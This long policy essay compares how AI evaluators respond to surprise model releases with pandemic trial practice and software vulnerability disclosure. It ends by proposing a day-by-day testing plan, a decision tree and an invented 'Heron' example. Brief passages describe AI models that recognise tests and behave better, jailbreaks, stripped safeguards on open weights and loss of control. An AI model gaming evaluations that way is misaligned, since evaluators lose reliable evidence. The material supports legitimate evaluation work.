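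The UK's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments shows how fast researchers can start a trial without a protocol approved in advance, if everyone gives the work priority. The researchers finished their draft protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, according to REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. One of the trial's leaders told The Biomedical Scientist, in *Which drugs work*, that this would normally take a year or 18 months. The trial had 10,000 patients by early May. Its first result, on 5 June, 87 days after the draft, was that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine had no clinical benefit. Within its first 100 days, the trial had also shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among severely ill patients by up to a third, according to UKRI's *Two years on*.

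Oxford Population Health, one of the departments that ran the trial, attributes much of the speed to the country's chief medical officers. They declared the trial a national priority, and approvals that normally took months or years came through in hours or days. The researchers also kept the trial simple. Its one main question was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. The patient information sheet was two pages long, enrolling a patient took about five minutes, and much of the data came from records the health service already kept. The protocol allowed the researchers to add new drugs while the trial was running.

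RECOVERY was less improvised than its nine-day setup suggests, because two established trials units supplied the staff and methods, and the funding came from a call for proposals in early February. Staff worked around the clock, which one of them admitted was not sustainable. The pandemic was also so large that the trial never lacked patients. When the UK team tried to study plague in Madagascar in 2017, it got emergency funding easily and began within two weeks, but the outbreak was already winding down. Even two weeks of preparation can be too long in a short outbreak, so having an approved protocol matters more there than it would have for RECOVERY.

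### Money before the appeal

Emergency responses also need money before donors have had time to give it. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies can release money within 24 hours of a request, according to WHO's *Allocations*. The early sums are often small. When Congo declared an earlier Ebola outbreak in September 2025, WHO released $500,000. In May 2026 the fund paid out $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness. In an ordinary appeal, WHO would have to explain what the money was for, which is difficult before anyone has investigated.

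The fund works only if donors refill it. According to WHO's annual report, *Contingency fund for emergencies*, it released nearly $52 million in 2024 and nearly $30 million in 2025, when it received only $10.6 million. Donors gave or pledged more than $17 million in the first half of 2026, yet WHO's mid-year update, *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026), still called the balance "critically low". The UN reported in April 2026 that WHO as a whole had missed roughly half of its output targets for 2025, partly because of financial pressure. Donors seem to find it easier to fund the response to a visible emergency than the ability to respond to the next one.

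### What evaluators could copy

Before a model appears, AI evaluators could agree on their first questions and on a standard form for reporting the answers. RECOVERY had one main question and got an answer, while the Ebola responders treated thousands of people without recording enough to learn why more of them survived. The form might cover the version tested, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts, the token budget and the older models used for comparison. Such a form would have made gaps obvious, such as the unnamed American models in the Kimi K3 assessment.

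Evaluators could also publish each finding when it is ready and revise it openly. RECOVERY announced its result on hydroxychloroquine while it was still testing other drugs. When a British aid worker caught Ebola in Congo, UKHSA's *UK providing specialist care to aid worker with Ebola* (2026) opened with a notice that the agency would update the page as it learned more. Evaluators should also state what changed in each revision, so that readers who acted on the first version can tell whether to reconsider. CAISI did not do this in its update on Kimi K3.

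An equivalent of 7-1-7 would time each step of an evaluation separately: from release to a working copy of the model, from there to a checked result, and from the result to publication. Outsiders can rarely tell how long each step took, although CAISI's dates for GLM-5.2 show that nine days passed between finishing the evaluation and publishing it. More computing power might have shortened the testing, but not that delay. Any such target should also include the time spent waiting for access. Otherwise it would make evaluators look faster than they are, as the 48-hour promise does for the UK team.

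Reviews after each event would show how teams spent their time. Uganda held its review while the response was still under way and published the embarrassing details, including the missing user accounts. AISI's public account of the changes it made after the August incident is a good precedent. If AISI published a similar review of its work on Kimi K3, other evaluators could learn what happened to the fuller test it had planned.

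### Where the comparison fails

Once Uganda's laboratories had a sample, they could sequence the virus without asking permission, because no company owns a pathogen. Evaluators of a closed model need the developer's permission to test it before launch. Open-weight models are closer to pathogens, since evaluators who have the weights can test them without asking. Outbreak teams do need permission to enter a country, but a government with an outbreak usually has a strong reason to want help, even if it fears for its trade and tourism. A developer that invites evaluators is asking them to look for faults in a product it is about to sell.

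An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a virus cannot do. A bad sample or faulty kit can give a laboratory a false result, but repeating the test on a fresh sample can expose the error. An evaluator who repeats a test of a model's honesty may get the same misleading answer every time. Outbreak response has no ready-made solution to this.

An outbreak usually starts with a few people, so a fast response can prevent most of the later cases. But a popular open-weight model can reach users around the world on its first day, and no response will contain it. A quick evaluation can only give defenders more time to prepare. Evaluators do have an advantage over the Ebola responders, who could never go back and collect the data they had missed. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run any missed tests later, because the weights stay the same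 unless someone changes them.

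## What do emergency vulnerability response teams show?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading private files or taking control of the computer. In some ways, responding to a serious vulnerability resembles model evaluation more than outbreak response does, because the faulty product usually has an owner whose cooperation outsiders often need. Defenders also have to act before anyone knows how much harm attackers will do.

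### Who handles a new flaw

In November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet. The people fighting it had no agreed place to send what they learned. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities ever since, passing information between the people who find them and the companies that can fix them.

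Other countries and companies set up similar teams, and in 1990 some of them formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), so that when something went wrong, a team in one country would already know whom to call in another. FIRST has no authority over its members. Large software companies also have product security teams, which receive reports and issue fixes.

Volunteers with no security team maintain many important programs. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists what they should set up before the first vulnerability report arrives, including a small response team, a private channel for reports, a way to write fixes out of public view, message templates, and an embargo list of people to warn early. Most of this takes little effort to set up in advance but is hard to improvise during an emergency.

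### From report to patch

In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the vendor (the software's maker) keep a flaw secret while the vendor repairs it. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into phases, which usually run in this order:

1. Somebody discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The recipient checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
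3. The vendor writes and tests a fix, usually a software patch.
4. The parties publish the flaw and the fix together, with an identifying number from the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw.
5. They press users to install the fix.

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until publication. It normally has an end date, because a vendor with unlimited time has little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Each extra organisation told early can prepare, but it can also leak the information. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the embargo is effectively over once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, whether or not a fix is ready. This rule means people don't have to argue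 about ending the embargo in the middle of a crisis.

The best-known broken embargo concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses in the design of most modern processors. Google researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to make their changes in public, and outsiders began to wonder why they were adding such a disruptive change so quickly. The press worked out much of the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

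The largest companies had most of their patches ready by then. Smaller cloud providers, some operating-system developers and CERT/CC learned about the flaws from the news. CERT/CC first advised replacing the processor, which was technically the only complete fix but impractical for almost everyone. It soon changed its advice to installing updates. Some of those updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and less than three weeks after the announcement Intel told customers to stop installing them. CERT/CC's job was to advise the public, but it had no time to prepare its advice because it was not told about the flaws during the seven months they were kept secret. An evaluator that first sees a model on launch day is in much the same position.

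### Two ways of ranking urgency

Response teams receive far more reports than they can handle at once, so they need a way to rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains, gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon, uses a decision tree to select an action.

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021, shows the difference. Log4j is a free component that programs use to record what they do. An attacker could type a specially written line of text into a login box, for example, and if Log4j recorded it, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it.

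To calculate a basic CVSS score, an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw and looks up a fixed number for most of the answers. Log4Shell got the worst answer to every one. An attacker could use it across a network, without special conditions, without an account and without any action by the victim, so its exploitability was

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

It also posed a high threat to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. Each counts as 0.56, and together they give 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915. Because the damage could spread beyond Log4j itself, another formula converts this into an impact of 6.05. The score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 6.05), or about 10.7, which the system caps at 10.0.

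That score was correct, but it would also have been 10.0 two weeks earlier, when only the finder and a few volunteers knew about the flaw. CVSS scores can be adjusted for whether attack code exists and for an organisation's own circumstances, but published scores usually leave these adjustments out. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, which of their systems are exposed and how much damage an attack would do to their business.

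SSVC builds such questions in. The version in the guide that CISA (2022), the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote for public bodies and critical infrastructure has four:

- Is there no known exploit, a public example of one, or evidence of real attacks?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control?
- How much do essential services and public well-being depend on the affected system?

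The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means the same but with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. An attacker could automate Log4Shell and gain total control, so the label depends on the other two answers. CISA's tree, applied in hindsight, gives these results:

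| Evidence about Log4Shell | Low importance of the system | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public exploit and no attacks | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public example of an exploit | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Real attacks | Attend | Act | Act |

The CVSS score is 10.0 in all nine cells. But the decision tree gives different results for a hospital's patient records and a server that shows the canteen menu, and its results change with the evidence.

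A decision tree also works when some answers are missing. Suppose a hospital knows that attackers are using a flaw in an essential system, but not whether they can automate the attack or how much control it gives them. Of the four possible combinations of answers, three end in Act and one in Attend, so the hospital can call its managers now and find out the rest later. To use a severity score, it would have to guess the missing numbers and then still decide how to respond to a score of, say, 8.1.

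CISA doesn't allow analysts to answer "unknown". They must make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This forces a decision, but it can also make a guess look more certain than it is. CISA acknowledges that the approach needs reliable historical evidence, which is scarce for a new kind of product. It also advises analysts to date their answer about exploitation because that answer changes often.

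A single decision tree can't serve every organisation, because they make different decisions. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that the centre uses one tree to decide whether to decline, track or coordinate a case, and another to decide whether to publish.

### Deadlines for flaws under attack

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws. In November 2021 it started a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave agencies two weeks to fix recent ones and six months to fix older ones. The catalogue became popular well beyond government because it shows which flaws attackers have used, which a severity score doesn't.

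CISA (2026) replaced these deadlines on 10 June with a directive that takes more account of risk and cites AI as a reason why defenders may have less time. An agency now considers whether its system is reachable from outside, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether it gives total control. CISA supplies the last three answers itself. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells software for managing vulnerabilities, describes the resulting deadlines:

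| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In the catalogue, and gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not in the catalogue, but exposed, automatable and gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws in the catalogue | 14 days |
| Some lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw with partial control on an internal system | 60 days |
| None of the four conditions | next scheduled upgrade |

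When CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws needed fixing within three days, and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. This is only one agency, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from letting teams postpone fixes that aren't urgent.

CISA also sets a timetable for the first three days, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Within two hours of a new entry in the catalogue, the agency should decide whether the shortest deadline applies and call in its team. Within a day, it should save any evidence that switching off the computer would erase, then install the patch. It analyses the evidence on the second day and writes its report on the third.

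Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the full set of deadlines. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch or attacks that CISA hasn't yet catalogued. Ordinary organisations are much slower. Tenable cites Verizon figures showing that they fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days.

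CISA acts before it knows how much damage attackers have done. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday, 27 October, that agencies had two days left to address flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites, while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

### Log4Shell by date

The fullest public account of an emergency response is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government set up the board, a group of officials and industry experts, to study major incidents, and this was its first case. The board heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals in 90 days.

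| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 29 November | Apache's volunteers begin reviewing a fix, in public |
| 6 December | They post a test version of the repaired software, without a warning |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
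| 10 December | Apache releases the fix early, and CISA issues a warning and adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| 13 December | CISA opens a public list of affected products |
| 14 December | Apache fixes a second flaw, while the internet company Cloudflare sees 400 attempted attacks a second |
| 17 December | CISA orders federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks |
| 18 and 28 December | Apache fixes two more flaws |

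Apache had decided that an embargo was impractical because so many products contained Log4j. It also wrote its code in the open, so anyone could see the fix before its official release. The Chinese security company's post analysed the test version, and the board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had found the flaw from the public fix, though it couldn't confirm this. Within two hours of publication, one company saw a surge in attackers scanning for vulnerable systems.

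CISA moved quickly partly because it already had contacts. Members of a group it had recently formed with technology companies shared 17 threat analyses with it days before publishing them, and CISA set up chat channels where companies and officials could exchange information. A Dutch government agency and an independent researcher helped CISA start its list of affected products, and many others added to it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used a scoring framework and guidance process it had built after an emergency with Microsoft's email software earlier that year.

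Organisations that knew where they used Log4j did best, but few knew, because it was often buried inside other products and Apache had no list of users. Some companies had inventories of the components in their software, but no organisation the board consulted had used one to find Log4j. Defenders also had too much advice to read, because researchers, vendors, journalists and several governments all gave it at once, and each new fix replaced the last. Some organisations used CVSS scores to set priorities, but the scores gave no information about their own exposure.

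One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response, roughly 16 years of work for one person. The effort delayed other work, including fixes for other vulnerabilities, and the board warned that burnout could drive people out of the profession.

The board could not establish how much harm Log4Shell had done. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation seemed lower than many experts had predicted. But many victims collected no data or didn't report it, and defenders often couldn't tell attackers from researchers scanning for the same flaw. Akamai, an internet company, attributed about 57% of the activity in the first week to known malicious actors, while another firm attributed much of the early activity to security companies and researchers. So nobody can say whether the huge response prevented a disaster or the danger was smaller than it looked.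 I still think the response was justified, because defenders couldn't have known on 10 December how great the danger was.

### Single points of failure

Much of this system depends on a few organisations, most of them paid by the US government. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the CVE programme, warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Service continued, but security teams around the world discovered that their common numbering system depended on a single contract. Earlier that year the government had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

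The National Vulnerability Database failed more gradually. NIST, the agency that also houses CAISI, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the bare CVE entries. A backlog began to build in early 2024. According to NIST figures reposted on longform.social, submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The agency processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still had over 30,000 waiting.

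In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses and in other critical software. It moved unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it admitted that the new rules might miss some serious flaws, according to The Record. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw had supplied one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That organisation is often the vendor, so users have lost an independent second opinion on many flaws because NIST had too many to check.

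FIRST had forecast 66,000 CVEs for the whole of 2026, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that AI has been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April. Even at its record pace of 2025, NIST would have processed fewer than half of these CVEs. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly update in July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. Several large organisations had outages in November, possibly because they were patching in a hurry.

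The number of CVEs is a poor measure of danger because some of them describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one source and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached the US government's database, and one had a severity score of 10, since severity scores assume that the report is true.

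Accurate reports can be even more work. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for transferring data that has billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his talk from October, describes how worthless AI reports wore his team down until it stopped paying for reports in February. Better AI reports then arrived in large numbers. They are often technically correct but wrong about whether a bug is a security risk, and each takes hours or days to assess, though the repair is usually quick. In Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, Linux maintainers call themselves "completely overwhelmed".

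The US government has started a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### What carries over to AI models

Evaluators also depend on few institutions. CAISI produced all five of the first official results on open-weight models described earlier. If it lost its budget or had two surprise models in the same week, it isn't clear who would take over. With a network like FIRST, each evaluator would at least know whom to call at other institutes and at the developers. It would be much better to have a contact at a Beijing company such as Moonshot before a launch than to look for one on the day.

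Evaluators and developers could also agree in advance on who sees the findings, when secrecy ends and what would end it early. These rules need to vary with the type of finding. A working jailbreak helps attackers immediately, so evaluators have good reason to withhold the details while the developer repairs its filters, though secrecy protects very little once the model's weights are public. A hacking score such as Kimi K3's 32% gives attackers little they can use, so evaluators can publish it as soon as they have checked it.

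Reporting laws also affect who learns of a flaw. China requires companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried that this could give the Chinese government time to exploit the flaws before anyone had a patch. An evaluator that shares a dangerous finding with a developer, in any country, may therefore also be sharing it with that developer's government.

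Action labels would probably have helped with Kimi K3. Journalists produced one story about an epic failure and another about a completed network attack from the same assessment. A label stating whether hospitals and banks should change their plans would have been harder to misread. Evaluators could build a decision tree to assign such labels to AI models, but it would need different questions from CISA's, which rely heavily on evidence of real attacks. Waiting for proof that a model had been misused would often take too long. Attacks that exploit a software flaw leave traces in the victims' systems, but the developer of an open-weight model has no record of someone running it at home, and a victim may never learn that the attacker used a model.

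The remedy also differs. Log4Shell still endangers anyone who hasn't updated, and the board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or more, but an organisation that installs the patch is protected whatever others do. With an open-weight model, the attacker has their own copy and no reason to update it. Defenders can only repair the systems the model might attack, which is why Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of them early use of Mythos Preview. For most organisations, these repairs add to a patching queue that was already too long.

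## In what order should the tests be run?

An evaluator with a week can't run every test, so it should start with the quick ones that could change what somebody does next. No evaluator appears to have published a day-by-day plan for a surprise release. The plan below takes most of its parts from what developers, regulators and researchers have published. Its deadlines and decision tree are new and haven't been tried on a real release.

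### Two ways to clear a model

The Frontier Model Forum describes two quick ways to argue that a model needs no more testing. One, a relative assessment, is to show that the model is no more capable than one already judged acceptable. The other, a bottleneck assessment, is to show that the model does not remove a particular obstacle that now stops people from causing serious harm.

A relative assessment is usually faster because it relies mostly on automated benchmarks. It can clear a model that is weaker than one considered safe even without safeguards. It can also clear a model that is about equal to one that safeguards make safe, provided the new model will have similar safeguards. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a strict version of this argument. A developer can skip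 outside testing if it foresees no new way for the model to cause harm and the model's scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that adds to the risk.

The easiest case is a family of models from one company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model together. If the developer shows that the largest model is safe and gives the two smaller ones similar protections, the smaller ones need little further work. An outside evaluator testing a surprise model knows much less about how the developer made it, and can go wrong in several ways.

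A model with a low overall score can still be strong in one domain. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits, as The Decoder noted, and another model could do the reverse. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the Code's safety rules, therefore calls for benchmarks of general ability and of each specific risk. A closed model with good filters is also a poor comparison for an open-weight model, because people can remove the open-weight model's safeguards.

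Relative assessments can also let risk creep upwards. If evaluators approve each new model because it scores only five points higher than the last, the sixth will score 30 points higher than the one they first judged acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this in biology by measuring how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. Evaluators could likewise compare each new model with a fixed older model as well as the most recent one.

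A bottleneck assessment takes longer but doesn't need a comparable older model. Suppose making a weapon takes five independent steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of managing each of four steps but only a 2% chance of managing the hardest. The chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 1.3%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would increase this only to 2%, but one that raised the chance of managing the hardest step to 50% would increase it to 33%. Evaluators can therefore concentrate on the hardest step, and if the model doesn't help with it, the danger remains small.

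Identifying the hardest step is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that can't invent new biological threats might still help with weapons in ways nobody tested. Attackers might also combine two models that are good at different steps, or give one model tools that appear only after the evaluation.

### The first month

| When | Main work | Published practice | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
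| First hours | Identify the release, save evidence, read the developer's documents | Saving evidence first; the EU's list of what developers must report | Using that list to find missing tests |
| Day 1 | Quick benchmarks of general ability and each dangerous domain | Relative assessment against thresholds chosen beforehand | The one-day limit |
| Days 2 to 4 | Longer tests in any domain not yet cleared, and tests of safeguards | Bottleneck assessment | The order of the domains |
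| Days 5 to 7 | Recheck odd results and publish a preliminary assessment | The seven-day report on Kimi K3 | A recommended action in every report |
| By day 30 | Publish a full assessment | The EU's recommended minimum of 20 working days | Starting it in the first week |

Evaluators first need to know what they are testing. They should record who released the model, its version and settings, whose computers it runs on, and when any weights are due to be released. If they have the weights, they should publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files, so that other teams can confirm their copy is identical.

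The form of the model matters too. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service with its filter and reasoning on, then on another company's computers with both off. Testing the two forms separately was a good idea, but because the host, filter and reasoning all changed at once, it would be impossible to tell which change caused a difference in the results.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal written to invite criticism, recommends using the first six hours to save logs and record versions before anyone settles on an explanation. This advice also suits a surprise release, because a developer can change a hosted model or its documents without notice.

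The European Commission's code works well as a checklist for reading those documents. Developers that sign it must tell the EU's AI Office how they tested the model and got it to perform at its best, how its versions differ, and why no outside evaluator took part, if none did. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the developer's public documents don't mention biology, the evaluator should test it early, although the omission doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous.

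European officials may have little more to read than the public does. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send its full report up to 15 working days late, as long as it sends an interim one without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results, so officials could lack most of the evidence for that conclusion until three weeks after a launch.

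On day 1 the evaluator checks its set-up and runs the quick benchmarks. OpenAI has a similar first stage for its own models, with automated tests and "indicative thresholds" that it chooses in advance. An internal group then either decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability or asks for a "deep dive" with experts and longer tests.

Days 2 to 4 are for the domains that the quick benchmarks couldn't clear. The evaluator should start with the one furthest above its threshold or, if two are close, the one where harm would be harder to reverse. It can often test two domains at once, since hacking tests mainly need computing power and biology tests mainly need people. AISI's free tool optstop can save computing power by stopping a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. New experiments on deception would take too long, but the evaluator can read the hacking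 transcripts for signs of cheating.

The full assessment has to start before the preliminary one is finished. It takes twenty working days, or four calendar weeks, so a team that wants to finish by day 30 has to start within the first two days. Even then, the team probably won't have an uplift study of its own.

### What plans for AI incidents can add

Most published proposals for AI emergencies start after something has gone wrong. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident unusually broadly. Before a release, the developer would write a case for why its system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. A bad result from an outside evaluator could presumably count, even if nobody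 had misused the model.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting even earlier, with tests of dangerous capabilities before release. China's emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper suggests that the authorities base the first two on these tests, with safety measures planned for each level of result. This fits a frontier release well, but it assumes that somebody tests the model before launch.

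The most detailed scheme is a flowchart with eight criteria, from *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). It sorts incidents into those to escalate internationally, those that call for an alert, and those that need no international response. When the researchers tried it on ten cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they classed as a near miss.

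Gomez and colleagues' scheme escalates some events, including theft of a model's weights, before any harm has occurred. They took the idea from WHO's rules. *Global Public Health Security* explains that countries must report even a single case of smallpox immediately. California's AI law treats stolen weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. Gomez and colleagues' scheme also groups small incidents with a common cause, which could help evaluators notice a series of releases that each add only a little risk.

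A surprise release usually needs a milder response than these plans provide for. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and argues that confusing them leads to badly designed systems. An evaluation mostly serves to share information, so it should usually lead to a request or a warning. It is still unclear when a situation becomes an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

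### A decision tree for a release

Following Gomez and colleagues, the evaluator should go straight to officials, at any hour, on discovering that someone has stolen the weights, that the model is helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or that the developer has lost control of the model. Otherwise the evaluator works through four questions that lead to actions, as the SSVC decision trees do for software flaws.

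1. **Could the model be more dangerous than the reference model?** The reference is the strongest model of the same kind, open or closed, that evaluators have already judged acceptable. If the new model is no more capable in any dangerous domain and has safeguards at least as good, publish the scores and do no further work.
2. **Could it remove a bottleneck to serious harm?** If longer tests make this unlikely, continue to a full evaluation.
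3. **Could people who would misuse the model get this help from it?** If the safeguards seem to hold, continue to a full evaluation and test them harder.
4. **Can the developer still restrict the model?** If so, ask it to hold the release or the weights. If it can't or won't, warn defenders. Continue the full evaluation in either case.

For the first three questions, "we don't know" counts as yes. This makes false alarms more likely, but otherwise an evaluator could clear a model by not testing it.

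### An invented example

Suppose a little-known company launches a model called Heron on its own service on 3 May and promises to release the weights in ten days. Evaluators will compare Heron with the best open-weight model so far, using thresholds that officials chose months ago.

| Test on day 1 | Reference model | Threshold | Heron | Heron's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 300 questions | 62% | 67% | 55% | 49–61% |
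| Biology, 200 questions | 41% | 46% | 36% | 29–43% |
| Hacking, 60 tasks | 30% | 40% | 38% | 26–51% |

The evaluator clears a domain only if the whole interval is below the threshold. It clears Heron for biology but not for hacking. An evaluator that looked only at general ability, where Heron is seven points behind the reference, would have stopped testing here.

By 7 May, Heron has completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the reference model has never done. Officials had decided that one complete attack would count as possibly removing a bottleneck. Heron also attempts all 20 hacking tasks that the evaluator uses to test Heron's safeguards. The company isn't due to release the weights for another six days, so the evaluator asks it to hold them back. If the company refuses, defenders still get almost a week's notice.

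The hacking test has too few tasks, which the evaluator should have fixed beforehand. With 60 tasks, a model exactly as good as the reference would fail to clear the threshold slightly more than half the time. With 240, it would fail only about 9% of the time. The network test can err in the other direction, because a model that completes the attack one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

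Suppose Heron had scored only 21% on a 240-task hacking test. It would have cleared every domain, and the evaluation would have ended on day 1. But the company had also trained Heron to interpret photographs of laboratory experiments, which its documents didn't mention, and the biology test had only written questions. In June, a month after the weights came out, a university would have found that Heron could diagnose failed experiments from photographs better than most specialists. The tree's result would have been falsely reassuring, and it would have been too late to ask the company to hold anything back.

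The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider thorough testing for a model that can help with laboratory work in a new way, even if its general scores are low. In this example, the evaluator didn't know about the new ability, so it needs a rule for reopening a case. The European Commission's code has a useful list of reasons for a developer to update its report, including further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. Evaluators could also fully evaluate a few cleared models chosen at random. After a few years, they would have some idea of how often their quick tests miss something.

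### Choosing thresholds before the results

Officials should choose the threshold before the results come in, with advice from evaluators, because one chosen afterwards is easy to manipulate. A developer will want it above its model's score, while an agency that needs a bigger budget might prefer it below. Xiyue divides the work in a similar way, with experts working out what happened and accountable officials deciding which trade-offs society should accept.

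OpenAI's experience with Astra, then an unreleased model, shows how a written threshold can speed up a decision. The company had already published its definition of critical hacking ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. While testing continued, the company was already pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules.

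The Frontier Model Forum notes that writing down methods and scoring rules beforehand can stop evaluators from adjusting them to fit the results. But it warns that evaluators often discover faults in an experiment only while running it, so a fixed plan can be a mistake. A sensible compromise is to allow changes but publish the results under both the old and new rules.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is greater than

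F / (F + M).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act once the probability that the danger is real reaches about 5%. Asking a developer to wait a week does fairly little harm, so the threshold for that can be lower than for a public warning. Officials can also prepare the request and the warning in advance. Chatham House recommends such "off-the-shelf" strategies because decision-makers in a crisis don't have time to negotiate from scratch.

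WHO's decision tree for outbreaks gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect. Its criteria are that an event is serious, that it is unusual, and that it carries a significant risk of international spread or of restrictions on trade or travel. A country must report any event that meets two of them. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) applied these criteria to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time, and asked three experts which events had really been of international concern. The tree flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts identified and 80 of the other 129.

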